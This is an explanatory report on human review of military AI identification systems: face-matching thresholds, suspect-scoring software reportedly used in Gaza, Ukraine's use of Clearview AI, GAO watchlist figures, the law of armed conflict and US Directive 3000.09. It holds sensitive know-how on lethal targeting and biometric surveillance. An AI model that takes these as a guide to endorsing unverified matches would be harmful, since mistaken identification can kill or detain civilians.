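# Human review of military facial recognition and other AI identification systems

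## What military identification systems do and where a human reviews them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) software to work out who a person is, whether they belong to an armed group, or what an object in an image is. Soldiers and commanders rely partly on the output when they decide whether to open a gate, hold someone for questioning or order an attack. In human review, a person examines the output before anyone acts on it. Many governments, lawyers and campaigners want to make this review compulsory, but they disagree about what it must involve.

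Demand for these identification systems grew out of wars in which one side wears no uniform. *DOD Biometrics and Forensics* (2017), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the adversary US forces faced in Iraq and Afghanistan as "often indistinguishable from innocent civilians". Militaries regard the technology as critical because it removes individuals' anonymity, according to Zwanenburg's *Legal Issues Arising From the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics* (2026).

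### Three kinds of system

Biometric matching automatically recognises people by physical or behavioural traits such as the face, iris, fingerprints, voice or gait. The software compares a fresh sample with stored ones and returns a stored record that seems to belong to the same person. The US Army's newest field kit, which reached initial operational capability in May 2026, collects fingerprints, iris scans, face images and voice samples, according to the trade outlet Biometric Update's *US Army begins fielding next-generation battlefield biometrics system*.

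Scoring software measures how closely the data an intelligence service holds on a person, such as phone contacts or movements, resemble those of known members of an armed group. Anyone who scores above a chosen threshold becomes a suspected member. Journalists have reported systems of this type in Gaza. Because the output is a claim about the person's role rather than their identity, a reviewer can't check it by comparing two photographs, as with facial recognition. The reviewer can only go back to the data behind the score and ask whether an innocent person could have produced them.

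Object detection marks things in pictures, usually vehicles, weapons or positions in drone and satellite imagery. Project Maven is the best-known American programme. *Как в ВСУ появилась система Clarity с ИИ для ударов по целям*, published by the news outlet Focus in May 2026, describes a Ukrainian example called Clarity. The idea came after a drone operator flew over a Russian jamming system without noticing it, and a colleague spotted it because of an antenna near an ordinary-looking truck. Clarity uses such indirect signs to recognise hidden equipment and troops, calculates their coordinates and exports a report to Delta, the Ukrainian forces' battlefield-information system. Its developers say that this cuts the processing of one flight's footage from six hours to about 20 minutes. Reviewers who used to watch the footage now look at what the software flags, and may never see what it misses.

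Forces can use the three systems in sequence. A score puts a man on a list, a face search finds him at a checkpoint, and object detection marks the car he drives away in. If the score is wrong, the two later systems can work perfectly and still lead soldiers to a civilian.

### How a face search works

Facial recognition is used for verification and one-to-many identification. Verification checks a claimed identity. For example, when a worker presents a pass at a base gate, the software compares his face with the one on file under that name. In one-to-many identification, there is no claimed identity, so the software compares one face with every face in a database, which may be a watchlist (the people a force is looking for) or something much larger. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) makes the same distinction and associates one-to-many identification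 with investigations.

When a soldier photographs a man at a checkpoint and runs an identification, the software first finds the face in the picture, turns it upright, crops it and shrinks it. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) gives typical sizes of between 112 by 112 and 256 by 256 pixels, too coarse to show pores or single hairs. A neural network then converts the pixels into a template, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the network on pictures of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people. They aim for photographs of the same person to yield similar templates despite changes in light, pose, expression and age, and for photographs of different people to yield dissimilar ones.

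Next the software compares the new template with the stored ones and computes a similarity score for each pair. Two photographs of a face are never identical, so someone has to set a threshold, the minimum score that counts as a match. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation from the US standards institute NIST, treats the threshold as a policy choice that belongs to the system's owner.

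In Grother's worked example, the owner's settings determine how many candidates the reviewer sees. A search produces eight candidates, with scores of 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and so on down to 0.016. If the owner sets the threshold at zero and asks for up to eight candidates, the reviewer receives all eight. If the owner sets it at 3.0, the reviewer receives only the first. The
 second candidate misses the threshold by 0.002, so the reviewer doesn't learn that two people in the database look almost equally like the man in the photograph. Grother calls the arrangement with the zero threshold "investigation". He calls the opposite extreme "lights out", where the system's conclusion stands as the answer and no human looks at candidates. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (2025) describes the same two settings, the number of candidates and the threshold, in the face searches that British police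 run.

Anyone who sets up a review should ask for both settings first, because they determine what the reviewer can see. With a zero threshold, the list fills up whether or not the man is in the database, so the reviewer must be free to answer "none of these".

A reviewer cannot interpret a raw score without knowing the algorithm's scale and match threshold. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. One from 2025 scored the pair at 0.4118, a strong match on its scale. One from 2014 gave a higher score, 0.562, but failed to match them. A third, from 2024, returned 6803.72, also a strong match.

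Two errors are possible. A false positive is a reported match between photographs of two different people; a false negative is a failure to report a match between two photographs of the same person. The terms carry over to the other kinds of system: a tractor that the software flags as a rocket launcher is a false positive, a launcher that it overlooks is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and produces more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. (How often each occurs depends heavily on the photographs and on the size of the database, and needs testing and some arithmetic.)

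At this point a human can check details that the algorithm typically ignores, such as scars and moles. The National Academies note that forensic examiners prefer high-resolution images because a mark visible in one photograph and absent from the other can rule out a match, even between identical twins. A reviewer who receives only the small crop loses this advantage.

### A match gives a name, and the rest is a second decision

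A correct match means only that two samples come from the same person. Whether soldiers may lawfully attack or detain that person depends on his actions, his role and what is happening when they find him.

The US Department of Defense keeps a central repository, the Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS), for people who are not US nationals. Its watchlist is a subset of that repository. According to a 2019 article reposted by the website Cause Action Clarion, the military can add data to ABIS from detainees, voter enrolment and the vetting of job applicants. A match in ABIS may therefore mean that a person is a wanted bomb-maker or only that he once applied for a job on a base.

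Even a match to a suspicious record doesn't establish that a person is a threat. Police Chief Magazine's *Forensics and Biometrics* describes a hypothetical case in which US forces detain fighters after a skirmish and send their biometric samples to the database. Two of them match a sample that investigators had collected at a place containing bomb-making materials. Analysts then study the match together with the associated information, because the match ties a person to a place, and people leave fingerprints in houses for many reasons. A watchlist entry is likewise an earlier analyst's judgement, and it can become outdated. Biometric Update's *US Army’s new battlefield biometrics system raises security, data retention questions* reports that the military's retention periods for biometric records can exceed a century.

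Human review thus happens at two points, and it helps to describe them separately. At the first, a reviewer judges whether the images show the same person, which requires both images, the other candidates, and some skill at comparing faces. At the second, someone decides what to do about the match, which requires the reason for the listing, its date, other intelligence, and knowledge of the law and of the scene. One person is seldom well placed to do both, because the examiner who can compare photographs works in a rear office and the patrol leader is the one who knows the street.

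In practice, the first point of human review is easy to overlook. Biometric Update's *US defense bill sustains military biometric identification infrastructure* reports that Army budget documents describe "automated and manual" matching that helps troops identify and detain people, so human examiners take part at some stage. But according to GAO, the field receives a match/no-match response. In fiscal year 2016, this took between 1 and 11 minutes on average, depending on the priority of the request. A soldier who receives only the word "match" cannot check the result and has to trust that someone else did.

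GAO found in 2012 that units in Afghanistan could lose access to the transmission network for hours to weeks at a time. During such a gap, a patrol has to release the person it has stopped, hold him while it waits, or rely on the smaller watchlist on its own device. Access is also limited when an ally holds the data. In the "ping and ring" networks that Zwanenburg describes, one state sends biometric data to query another's database and, if there is a match, gets back a reference number and a point of contact. The requesting state cannot directly access the stored biometric data or its context. Until the other state agrees to share more, both points of review can rely only on what that state tells them.

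Debates about military AI often distinguish between a human "in the loop," who must approve each particular action before the system can take it, and a human "on the loop," who supervises and can stop a system that acts by itself.

Neither term specifies which of the two questions the human has examined. A commander who personally approves every strike is in the loop even if nobody has compared the photographs. *Biometric Technologies and Global Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) raises the possibility of an autonomous weapon that carries a database of preapproved human targets and finds and attacks them without a communications link. The United States is not publicly known to possess such weapons, though it has no prohibition on building them. A human could review the weapon's target list before launch, but nobody could review the match, because it would happen in flight.

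### Ranking the uses by what an error costs

Militaries use the same software for very different purposes, and human review that is adequate for one would be reckless for another. A workable way to rank these uses is by how badly a false positive would hurt the wrongly identified person and whether anyone could put it right.

| Use | What a false positive can do | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
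| Naming the dead | A family mourns a living man, or receives a stranger's body | Largely, once a DNA test or a phone call corrects the name |
| Finding hostages or abducted children | Searchers follow the wrong person and lose time | Usually, if they confirm the identity before a raid or a transfer |
| Checkpoints | Guards delay, turn away or threaten an innocent traveller | A delay, yes; a shooting, no |
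| Detention | An innocent person loses liberty and faces interrogation or trial | Only in part: release ends it, but the time is gone |
| Attack | Soldiers kill someone who was not the target, and perhaps bystanders | No |

Ranking these uses by the harm from false negatives would produce a different order. When a force searches for hostages, the more serious error is failing to find a captive, so it makes sense to set the threshold low and let reviewers work through long lists of candidates. Missing an attacker at a base gate can also be deadly. In an attack on a named person, a missed match often means a lost opportunity, which matters to a commander but is far less serious than killing the wrong person.

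The consequences of a match are hardest to predict at checkpoints. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, warned in remarks to Reuters, quoted by Security Affairs, that a mismatch at a checkpoint or in battle could lead to civilian deaths. Armed, nervous guards who see "match" on a screen may not ask questions before acting. It seems prudent to design the review for the most serious action a match could trigger, rather than the one operators intend when they run the search.

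### Clearview AI in Ukraine

In Ukraine, one tool spread quickly across the categories in that table. The American company Clearview AI has collected billions of face images from public websites, many of them from Russian social media, and sells searches of them. It offered Ukraine free access shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Bergengruen reports in *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* that by November 2023 more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies were using it and had run at least 350,000 searches. Officials credited it with identifying more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials.

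IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022), summarising Washington Post reporting, says that within the first two months of the war Ukraine had scanned the faces of more than 8,600 dead Russian soldiers and contacted 582 families, in some cases with a picture of the body. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, told Reuters in March 2022 that Ukraine was not using the software on its own fallen troops and gave no reason, according to TRT World's *Ukraine claims using facial recognition to identify slain Russian soldiers*. Ukraine relies on DNA to identify its own dead, which is slower but more reliable. UNN's *Almost 600,000 Ukrainian service members have provided DNA samples for identification* reports the number who have given samples for this purpose.

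Other uses followed, some of them listed further down the table. Prosecutors used Clearview to search images from Russian social media, such as family photographs, and traced 198 children whom Russia had taken from Ukraine. Guards used it to detect infiltrators at checkpoints. The prosecutor's office for Crimea identified more than 70 members of a pro-Russian militia, so the authorities could arrest them when they entered Ukrainian-held territory. The border service alone had identified more than 10,000 people by April 2023, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs of Ukraine (*CEO of Clearview AI, whose product identified the occupiers and traitors*, 2023). They ranged from Russian soldiers and propagandists to captured Ukrainians and suspects in ordinary offences.

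These figures show how many identifications were made, but not how many were mistaken. Leonid Tymchenko, a deputy interior minister, told Bergengruen that the software seemed to return an exact hit every time, often even for faces with closed eyes or burns. In many cases, however, he had no independent way to discover a failure. A Clearview hit also provides less information than a watchlist hit, because it links a face to a web page, with a name and perhaps a hometown, but includes no analyst's finding that the person is dangerous.

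The known safeguards for human review are limited. Clearview says its matches should only be a starting point for an investigation. Its then chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told The Record that administrators in the Ukrainian agencies can audit searches and withdraw accounts. Such audits can catch misuse afterwards, but they don't require anyone to check a match before an arrest.

Bergengruen describes no attack on a person identified by Clearview. In March 2026, however, the US Army ordered five Clearview licences for a special forces command, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI contract links Army special forces to wider intelligence ecosystem*. The Army's written justification was that without Clearview it is hard to "identify high-value targets" with the required accuracy. That phrase could refer to people the Army wants to capture, watch or kill.

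### The American watchlists and the figure of 1,700

The most often quoted figures for Iraq and Afghanistan come from one sentence by GAO. In August 2017, it told Congress that since 2008 the Department of Defense had used biometric and forensic capabilities to capture or kill 1,700 people, deny 92,000 people access to military bases, and identify 213,000 people and place them on its biometrically enabled watchlist.

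Later accounts of GAO's figure omit some of its qualifications. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 paper on biometrics and global security reasonably gives the period as 2008 to 2017, but credits the 1,700 to biometric technologies alone. GAO's figure also includes forensics, such as fingerprints and DNA recovered from explosives and weapons, and covers operations worldwide, not only the two wars. The article on Cause Action Clarion describes the department as arresting or killing people "on the basis of" matches, which is a stronger claim than GAO's. A match may have led soldiers to a person, or it may have confirmed the identity of someone they already held.

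GAO's sentence does not separate the people captured from those killed. It also does not separate matches by face, iris, fingerprint and DNA, so the 1,700 figure is not a measure of facial recognition. GAO was auditing requirements, funding and procurement, and did not examine whether the matches were right or what reviewers did with them. The figure shows that the United States has acted on such matches at scale, including with lethal force, but not how well it has done so.

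In GAO's count, the department turned away about 54 people at a base gate for every person captured or killed. Most of the counted decisions that a reviewer could have corrected were therefore denials of base access, where an error loses someone a job or a delivery contract and is seldom noticed.

Slides by the director of the Pentagon's biometrics agency, reproduced in the same Clarion article, show 4,467 watchlist matches in the first half of 2019, or about 25 a day. The Army's new field kit can search more than 13 million identities in ABIS. The Army has published no error rates or matching thresholds for the kit, so outsiders cannot tell how closely a stranger at a checkpoint must resemble someone in the database to be flagged as a match.

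## What the law of armed conflict requires before anyone acts on a match

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has no rule on facial recognition. Zwanenburg finds no treaty that specifically regulates military biometrics or AI, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Older, more general rules apply instead. The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that this law covers future weapons as well as past ones, and Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC’s GC IV 2025 Commentary* applies the same reasoning to biometrics and AI. A lawyer assessing a face match therefore asks much the same questions as one assessing an informant's tip.

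Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but customary law still binds them. Customary law develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, so a reviewer working with either country's forces needs to know which of the Protocol's rules are also customary law.

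### The rules in the order a reviewer meets them

| Rule in Additional Protocol I | What the reviewer has to ask | Does it bind states outside the Protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction, Article 48 | May we attack this person or object at all? | Yes, as custom |
| Civilian status in case of doubt, Article 50(1) | If we are unsure, are we treating the person as a civilian? | Open to dispute |
| Verification, Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Have we done everything feasible to check? | Very probably, in conflicts with armed groups too |
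| Weapons review, Article 36 | Did anyone examine whether this system is lawful before we fielded it? | Unsettled |

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the prevailing view, a force may also attack members of an organised armed group who have a continuing combat role, even when they are not fighting.

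A face match is useful when a force already has good grounds to regard a named man as a fighter and needs to know whether the man on the camera is him. Even then, as Andersin argues in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (2025), whoever relies on the match must make a legal assessment of the man's status. A match adds nothing when a man is firing at a patrol, because he is a lawful target whoever he is.

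Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt about whether he is one. Every similarity score leaves some doubt, and so does most intelligence from human sources. If the slightest doubt triggered the rule, forces could hardly ever attack anyone out of uniform. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. That reading is workable, but someone has to decide how much doubt is substantial.

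Article 57(2)(a)(i), the rule closest to a reviewer's daily work, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) argues that this duty covers the whole process: deciding which class of people a force may attack, choosing the software and the features it looks for, setting the threshold, classifying each person, and finding that person afterwards.

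The argument is that a narrower duty could leave civilians unprotected. Lawyers might carefully study the evidence on a factory and conclude that it is a military objective, but their work would protect nobody if pilots then bombed from too high up to tell it from the civilian factory nearby. NATO's 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was a mistake of this kind, because the planners had taken the embassy for a different building. If Wolf is right, an engineer or staff officer who sets a match threshold is taking a legal precaution, or failing to take one, long before a reviewer sees a face.

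Even when the target has been verified as a fighter, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

### A duty of effort

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, but they do not breach this duty if they do so and still kill a civilian by mistake. They do breach it if they check nothing, even if the target turns out to be a fighter. The outcome of a strike is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone reviewed it properly, and an investigator needs the record of what people knew and did beforehand.

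The duty to verify a target extends only to what is "feasible", which states usually take to mean practicable or practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf contrasts this duty with the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects, which states must obey however great the burden. When deciding whether to make a further check, a commander may weigh the civilians it would spare against the risk that it will slow an operation, tie up analysts, expose troops or let a target escape.

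Suppose a change to the software would halve the number of wrong flags but delay the system's use by a month. If two flags in ten are wrong, the change would prevent 100 wrong flags in every 1,000. If one in 100 is wrong, it would prevent five. The delay is the same, so the law may require the change in the first case but not in the second. A force that has never measured its error rate cannot weigh the benefit against the delay, which is why Wolf lists measuring that rate as a separate precaution.

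This approach is weak because the attacker estimates both sides of the balance, usually from secret data. But Wolf argues that using a system may amount to an indiscriminate attack if it wrongly flags people at an extremely high rate and its human operators don't correct the errors. An indiscriminate attack is unlawful even if avoiding it would put the attacker at a military disadvantage.

### How certain an attacker must be

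Lawyers broadly agree that an attacker need not be absolutely certain, but they disagree about how certain he must be. In the *Galić* case of 2003, a trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable, in the attacker's circumstances and with the information he had, to believe that the target was a combatant. Israel's Supreme Court set a stricter standard in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It required the army to have thoroughly verified information about a civilian's identity and activity before attacking him for taking part in hostilities, and it placed a heavy burden of proof on the army. A face match is evidence only of identity, so the army would need other evidence of the civilian's activity.

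Other lawyers favour a sliding scale, on which the certainty required depends on the situation. This makes sense where waiting is dangerous, since a sentry with seconds to act cannot check an identification as thoroughly as a planning cell with a week. Lowering the standard because the target is important is harder to defend. A civilian who resembles a senior commander would then have less protection than one who resembles a foot soldier, although neither has done anything to lose it.

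These tests are built around single decisions and do not resolve a problem that scoring systems add. Suppose nine in ten people above a threshold are fighters. A planner looking at one name might call his belief that the person is a fighter reasonable, but a planner who approves a list of 1,000 such names knows that about 100 of them are civilians, though not which ones. Raising the threshold reduces the share of civilians on the list but misses more fighters. In an example Wolf gives, a person who fits a profile completely is a fighter 99% of the time, but only half of all fighters fit it completely. To defend a threshold, the commander has to put figures on both errors, civilians wrongly included and fighters missed, and no treaty supplies those figures.

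### Is a match enough, and is a quick check enough?

There is a serious legal case for using facial recognition in attacks. Armed forces seldom rely on a match alone; they add it to other intelligence. If they already have good grounds to regard someone as a lawful target and only need to establish whether the man in view is him, a good match may be more reliable than a tired soldier with a photograph. Andersin accepts part of this argument, saying that the technology can improve identification, although poor angles, shadows and crowds make wrong matches more likely.

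A commander who orders his unit to fire as soon as a match arrives, before anyone can corroborate it, is in no better legal position than if a drone had fired by itself. Relying on a system that is too unreliable for the task may also breach a duty of care. A mistaken attack would then arguably count as indiscriminate, and as an arbitrary killing under human rights law. If the person hit by mistake turns out to be a lawful target anyway, the attack ordinarily does not breach the principle of distinction, but the attacker has still failed to verify the target.

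The value of having several sources depends on where they came from. Suppose a phone record puts a man on a list, an analyst takes his photograph from the account linked to that phone, and a camera then matches the photograph. The file contains three items, but all three are worthless if the phone belonged to his cousin. A reviewer should trace each item to its origin before counting it as corroboration.

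Human confirmation can still be useful after software beats people at recognising faces in field conditions, provided the reviewer does a different job from the software. Defenders of the technology also expect confirmation to become pointless at that stage. Wolf distinguishes a reviewer who checks whether the software's answer seems right from the same data from one who uses information the software has not used. For example, a patrol leader who knows that the wanted man walks with a stick can reject a match that every face algorithm would accept, even if he is worse than the software at comparing faces.

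According to press reports, reviewers in Gaza sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name and checked mainly that the target was male. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Andersin argues that such a check cannot satisfy the principle of distinction under any circumstances. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, wrote in the institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that verification was negligible if the reports are taken at face value.

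However, the length of a review is a poor measure of whether the target was verified. Twenty seconds may be enough for a commander who only confirms that nothing has changed since an analyst spent a day on the file, while an hour achieves little if the reviewer sees only a score. Andersin herself concedes in the longer article that it is unclear how much time the law requires. What the reviewers checked supports her conclusion better than how long they took. Confirming that a target is male catches wrongly flagged women but no wrongly flagged men, so those men were not verified unless somebody examined them more closely at another stage.

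The breach also fits Article 57 better than Article 48. Article 57 governs how much care an attacker must take, while an honest and reasonable mistake does not by itself violate the rule of distinction in Article 48. But a force that knows a large share of its list is wrong and does nothing to find the errors can hardly claim to be distinguishing civilians from combatants.

Neither Andersin nor the technology's defenders would permit an attack on an unreliable match that nobody had meaningfully checked. They disagree about reliable matches, where the defenders would eventually let the software confirm the target alone and Andersin would keep a human legal assessment. Her position is stronger as long as the software recognises only faces, because it could correctly match a wanted fighter who has surrendered or is lying wounded, and the law forbids attacking him in either case.

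### When the system itself needs legal review

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Zwanenburg concludes that biometric systems are in principle neither weapons nor methods of warfare, so they need this review only when a force integrates them into a new weapon or method. A drone that selects people by face would therefore need review, but a handheld scanner at a gate would not.

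Software that nominates targets for human review is a harder case. Wolf describes the joint classification of targets by software and human operators as a method of warfare. If that is right, Article 36 applies to the nomination system and its reviewers as a unit, and a state would have to examine how many errors get past both. Doing so seems sensible either way, since guards may also shoot relying on a scanner that no weapons lawyer has examined.

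The law may sometimes require biometrics. Zwanenburg reports legal scholar Leah West's argument that armed forces may have to use facial recognition where they have it, because it can reduce civilian casualties. Andersin finds support for a similar reading in the phrase "everything feasible". The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor also wrote that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly.

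This argument is most convincing when operators hold fire because the man in view doesn't match the stored photograph, since they lose only a target if the system is wrong. Even if they have a duty to use the technology that way, it doesn't follow that they may fire on someone because he matches.

### Acceptable by day, unacceptable at night

Whether a system can be used lawfully can depend on the lighting. Murray (2024), in *Adapting a Human Rights-Based Framework to Inform Militaries’ Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Processes*, proposes that armed forces define an AI tool's intended benefit and circumstances of use, identify the possible harm, and support both with evidence or reasoned justification. In an example that Zwanenburg quotes, a force wants to use facial recognition to identify particular members of an armed group for attack, and its assessment may find the risk of false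 positives acceptable by day but unacceptable at night.

Some invented figures show what such an assessment might contain. By day, two matches in 100 are wrong, and a reviewer who compares the photographs catches one of them. At night, 20 in 100 are wrong. The reviewer has only the dark picture that the software used, so he catches five, and 15 innocent people remain on the target list. More reviewers working from the same picture would catch few of the remaining errors, because it lacks the detail they need.

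The force could forbid attacks based on night-time matches unless another kind of source, such as an intercepted call, confirms the person's identity. Or it could use those matches only to decide whom to keep watching until morning. Whether waiting is feasible depends on the case. Waiting carries little risk if the man is asleep in a known house. If he is planting a bomb, his conduct makes him a target even without the match.

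Darkness is one example of a change in conditions that makes earlier test results unreliable. Zwanenburg warns that a system trained and tested mainly on white faces is likely to be less accurate in an operation in Africa. He says human rights law arguably requires a fresh assessment at deployment, as well as the one during development. An approval should therefore record the conditions it covers, and a reviewer should be able to see when a match falls outside them.

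### Detention, occupation and forced scans

Human rights law also applies once a force is holding people. Zwanenburg reports broad support for the view that human rights treaties bind a state abroad, at least where it has effective control over people or an area. A detention centre plainly meets that test, but it is much less clear that an air strike on territory the attacker doesn't hold would. Where human rights law and the law of armed conflict conflict, the more specific rule from the law of armed conflict may take precedence.

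Under Article 78 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians, an occupying power may intern people only for imperative reasons of security. It must allow them to appeal and have a competent body review each case periodically, if possible every six months. A match may help explain why soldiers stopped someone, but the reviewing body must examine whether the person is dangerous now. The Convention's detailed rules apply to wars between states and to occupation. Treaty rules on detention in conflicts with armed groups are far less detailed.

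The law also applies to how biometric data is collected. Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention entitles protected civilians to respect for their persons and honour, and Article 31 prohibits "physical or moral coercion" against them, in particular to obtain information. Andersin argues in her Lieber Institute piece that forcing displaced Palestinians through face scans at checkpoints may amount to such coercion.

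The argument depends on whether a face is "information" that someone obtains *from* a person. A camera that films a crowd compels nobody to reveal anything, but soldiers who use gunfire to drive people past it come much closer to coercion. Article 27 also allows the parties to take control and security measures that the war makes necessary, and an occupier would surely cite it to justify an identity check.

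The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a new commentary on the Convention in October 2025 that offers some guidance on technology. *Protecting civilians in good faith* (Henckaerts, 2025) presents the commentary as a practical guide to applying the Convention today. According to Just Security, the commentary's interpretation of Article 27 requires parties to take care that social media don't expose protected people to public curiosity. A unit that posts a detainee's matched photograph online would conflict with that rule. Andersin's interpretation of the law on scans themselves remains an argument, not settled law.

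The Third Geneva Convention requires a prisoner of war to give only his name, rank, date of birth and service number or equivalent. On one reading that Zwanenburg discusses, a captor may not compel him to provide biometric data. For civilians, apparent consent is a weak justification for collecting biometric data, because someone who accepts a scan to get food aid has hardly made a free choice.

The right to privacy also limits the storage and later use of data. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference. In practice, interference needs a legal basis, a necessary and proportionate purpose, safeguards and a remedy. West argues that privacy obligations will be minimal during intense fighting and become more demanding as violence subsides. Data collected in an emergency can therefore become unlawful to keep. Zwanenburg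 adds that a force which scans a person only to compare him with a database should not routinely store the new scan.

A state that gives biometric data to an ally may share responsibility if the ally then tortures the person it detains, or routinely ignores the rules on targeting. The reviewer therefore needs to know what the ally intends to do with a match before answering its query.

### Does the law require a human reviewer?

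None of the rules above expressly requires a human to examine each match before an attack. They place duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so people are accountable for the decision, but those people can reduce errors in several ways. For Wolf, a human check is one precaution alongside the choice of method, features and threshold. The law requires such a check when it is feasible and would catch errors that the other precautions miss.

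With current technology, the law will nearly always require human review of a match before a planned attack on a named person. A force that had hours to prepare would struggle to show that nobody could have compared the photographs or asked why the man was on the list. A force with only seconds to respond to incoming fire may have a good case that such checks were not feasible. In either situation, a reviewer who cannot detect mistakes contributes nothing to verification, even if he signs off on the match.

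Internment under the Fourth Geneva Convention is different. There the law requires the review itself, by a competent body, however accurate the match was.

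## What US defence policy requires of the human

US forces must follow the law of armed conflict and their department's policy, which can require more than the law does. The policy's strictest rules cover weapons that select targets by themselves. Much lighter rules apply to software that suggests a name or a building and leaves the decision to a human, although most known military identification systems work this way. Several of the rules changed in 2026, so anyone judging a past review has to find out which ones applied at the time.

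### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The central document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The department replaced it in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

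The directive doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate. A US government paper of August 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. The standard requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but it doesn't require manual control.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack enemy rocket launchers over a stretch of desert where intelligence shows nothing else, and limits the flight to 30 minutes. He has exercised judgement about the place, the time and the class of target, but nobody will check the image if the software mistakes a tractor for a launcher. In some circumstances, that could still be an appropriate level of judgement under the directive, so compliance doesn't prove that anyone reviewed a particular identification.

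The 2023 revision did not change this standard. It removed the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, but the new glossary defines an operator as a person. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities, said the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

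Other clauses are more specific and more useful to a reviewer. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and must show which actions they perform and which the system performs. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. The armed services must certify that operators have trained to exercise judgement. An operator whose weapon shows only the word "match" could cite these clauses to argue that its interface doesn't comply.

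The directive sets no acceptable error rate and no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, although the under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on such thresholds. The directive requires developers to minimise failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The glossary defines this as reducing the risk to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission.

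The concept of an unintended engagement also fits mistaken identity badly. If facial recognition wrongly matches a shopkeeper to a wanted commander, and an operator then selects the shopkeeper, an accurate missile will hit the person the operator selected. The engagement is arguably still unintended, because the operator meant to kill the commander, but testing the missile would not reveal the false match.

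### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that meets this definition is autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

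Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that testing was realistic, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.

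A substantial change to the algorithm, the intended targets or the environment requires a new approval. A weapon approved for use in open desert, for example, would need new approval before a force could use it in a crowded city. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole procedure in cases of urgent military need.

| System | Likely status under the directive | Senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
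| Face scanner at a base gate | Not a weapon, so outside the directive | No |
| Office software that ranks suspected fighters | Probably not a weapon system, so outside the directive | No |
| Armed drone that marks possible targets and waits for an operator to choose | Semi-autonomous weapon | No, but the testing and interface rules apply |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under supervision | Autonomous weapon for local defence against objects | No, but the testing and interface rules apply |
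| Drone that finds and attacks anyone who fits a description | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |
| Drone that seeks one named man by his face | Open to argument | Depends on the reading |

The directive can be read in two ways when a drone is sent to attack a named man. On the looser reading, the drone needs no senior approval because an operator has chosen the target, and a semi-autonomous weapon may use autonomy to acquire, track and identify potential targets provided the operator controls which individuals it engages. On the stricter reading, the drone does need approval, because the directive defines target selection as the *identification* of a target for engagement, and the software alone decides which man in the street is the wanted one. The stricter reading seems better, because a false positive would kill somebody no human had selected.

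### Software that only recommends targets

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. It doesn't cover a program that ranks suspected fighters on an office computer, because the program doesn't fire a weapon. The department can field such a program without senior approval, and the clauses on testing, interfaces and operator training don't apply to it.

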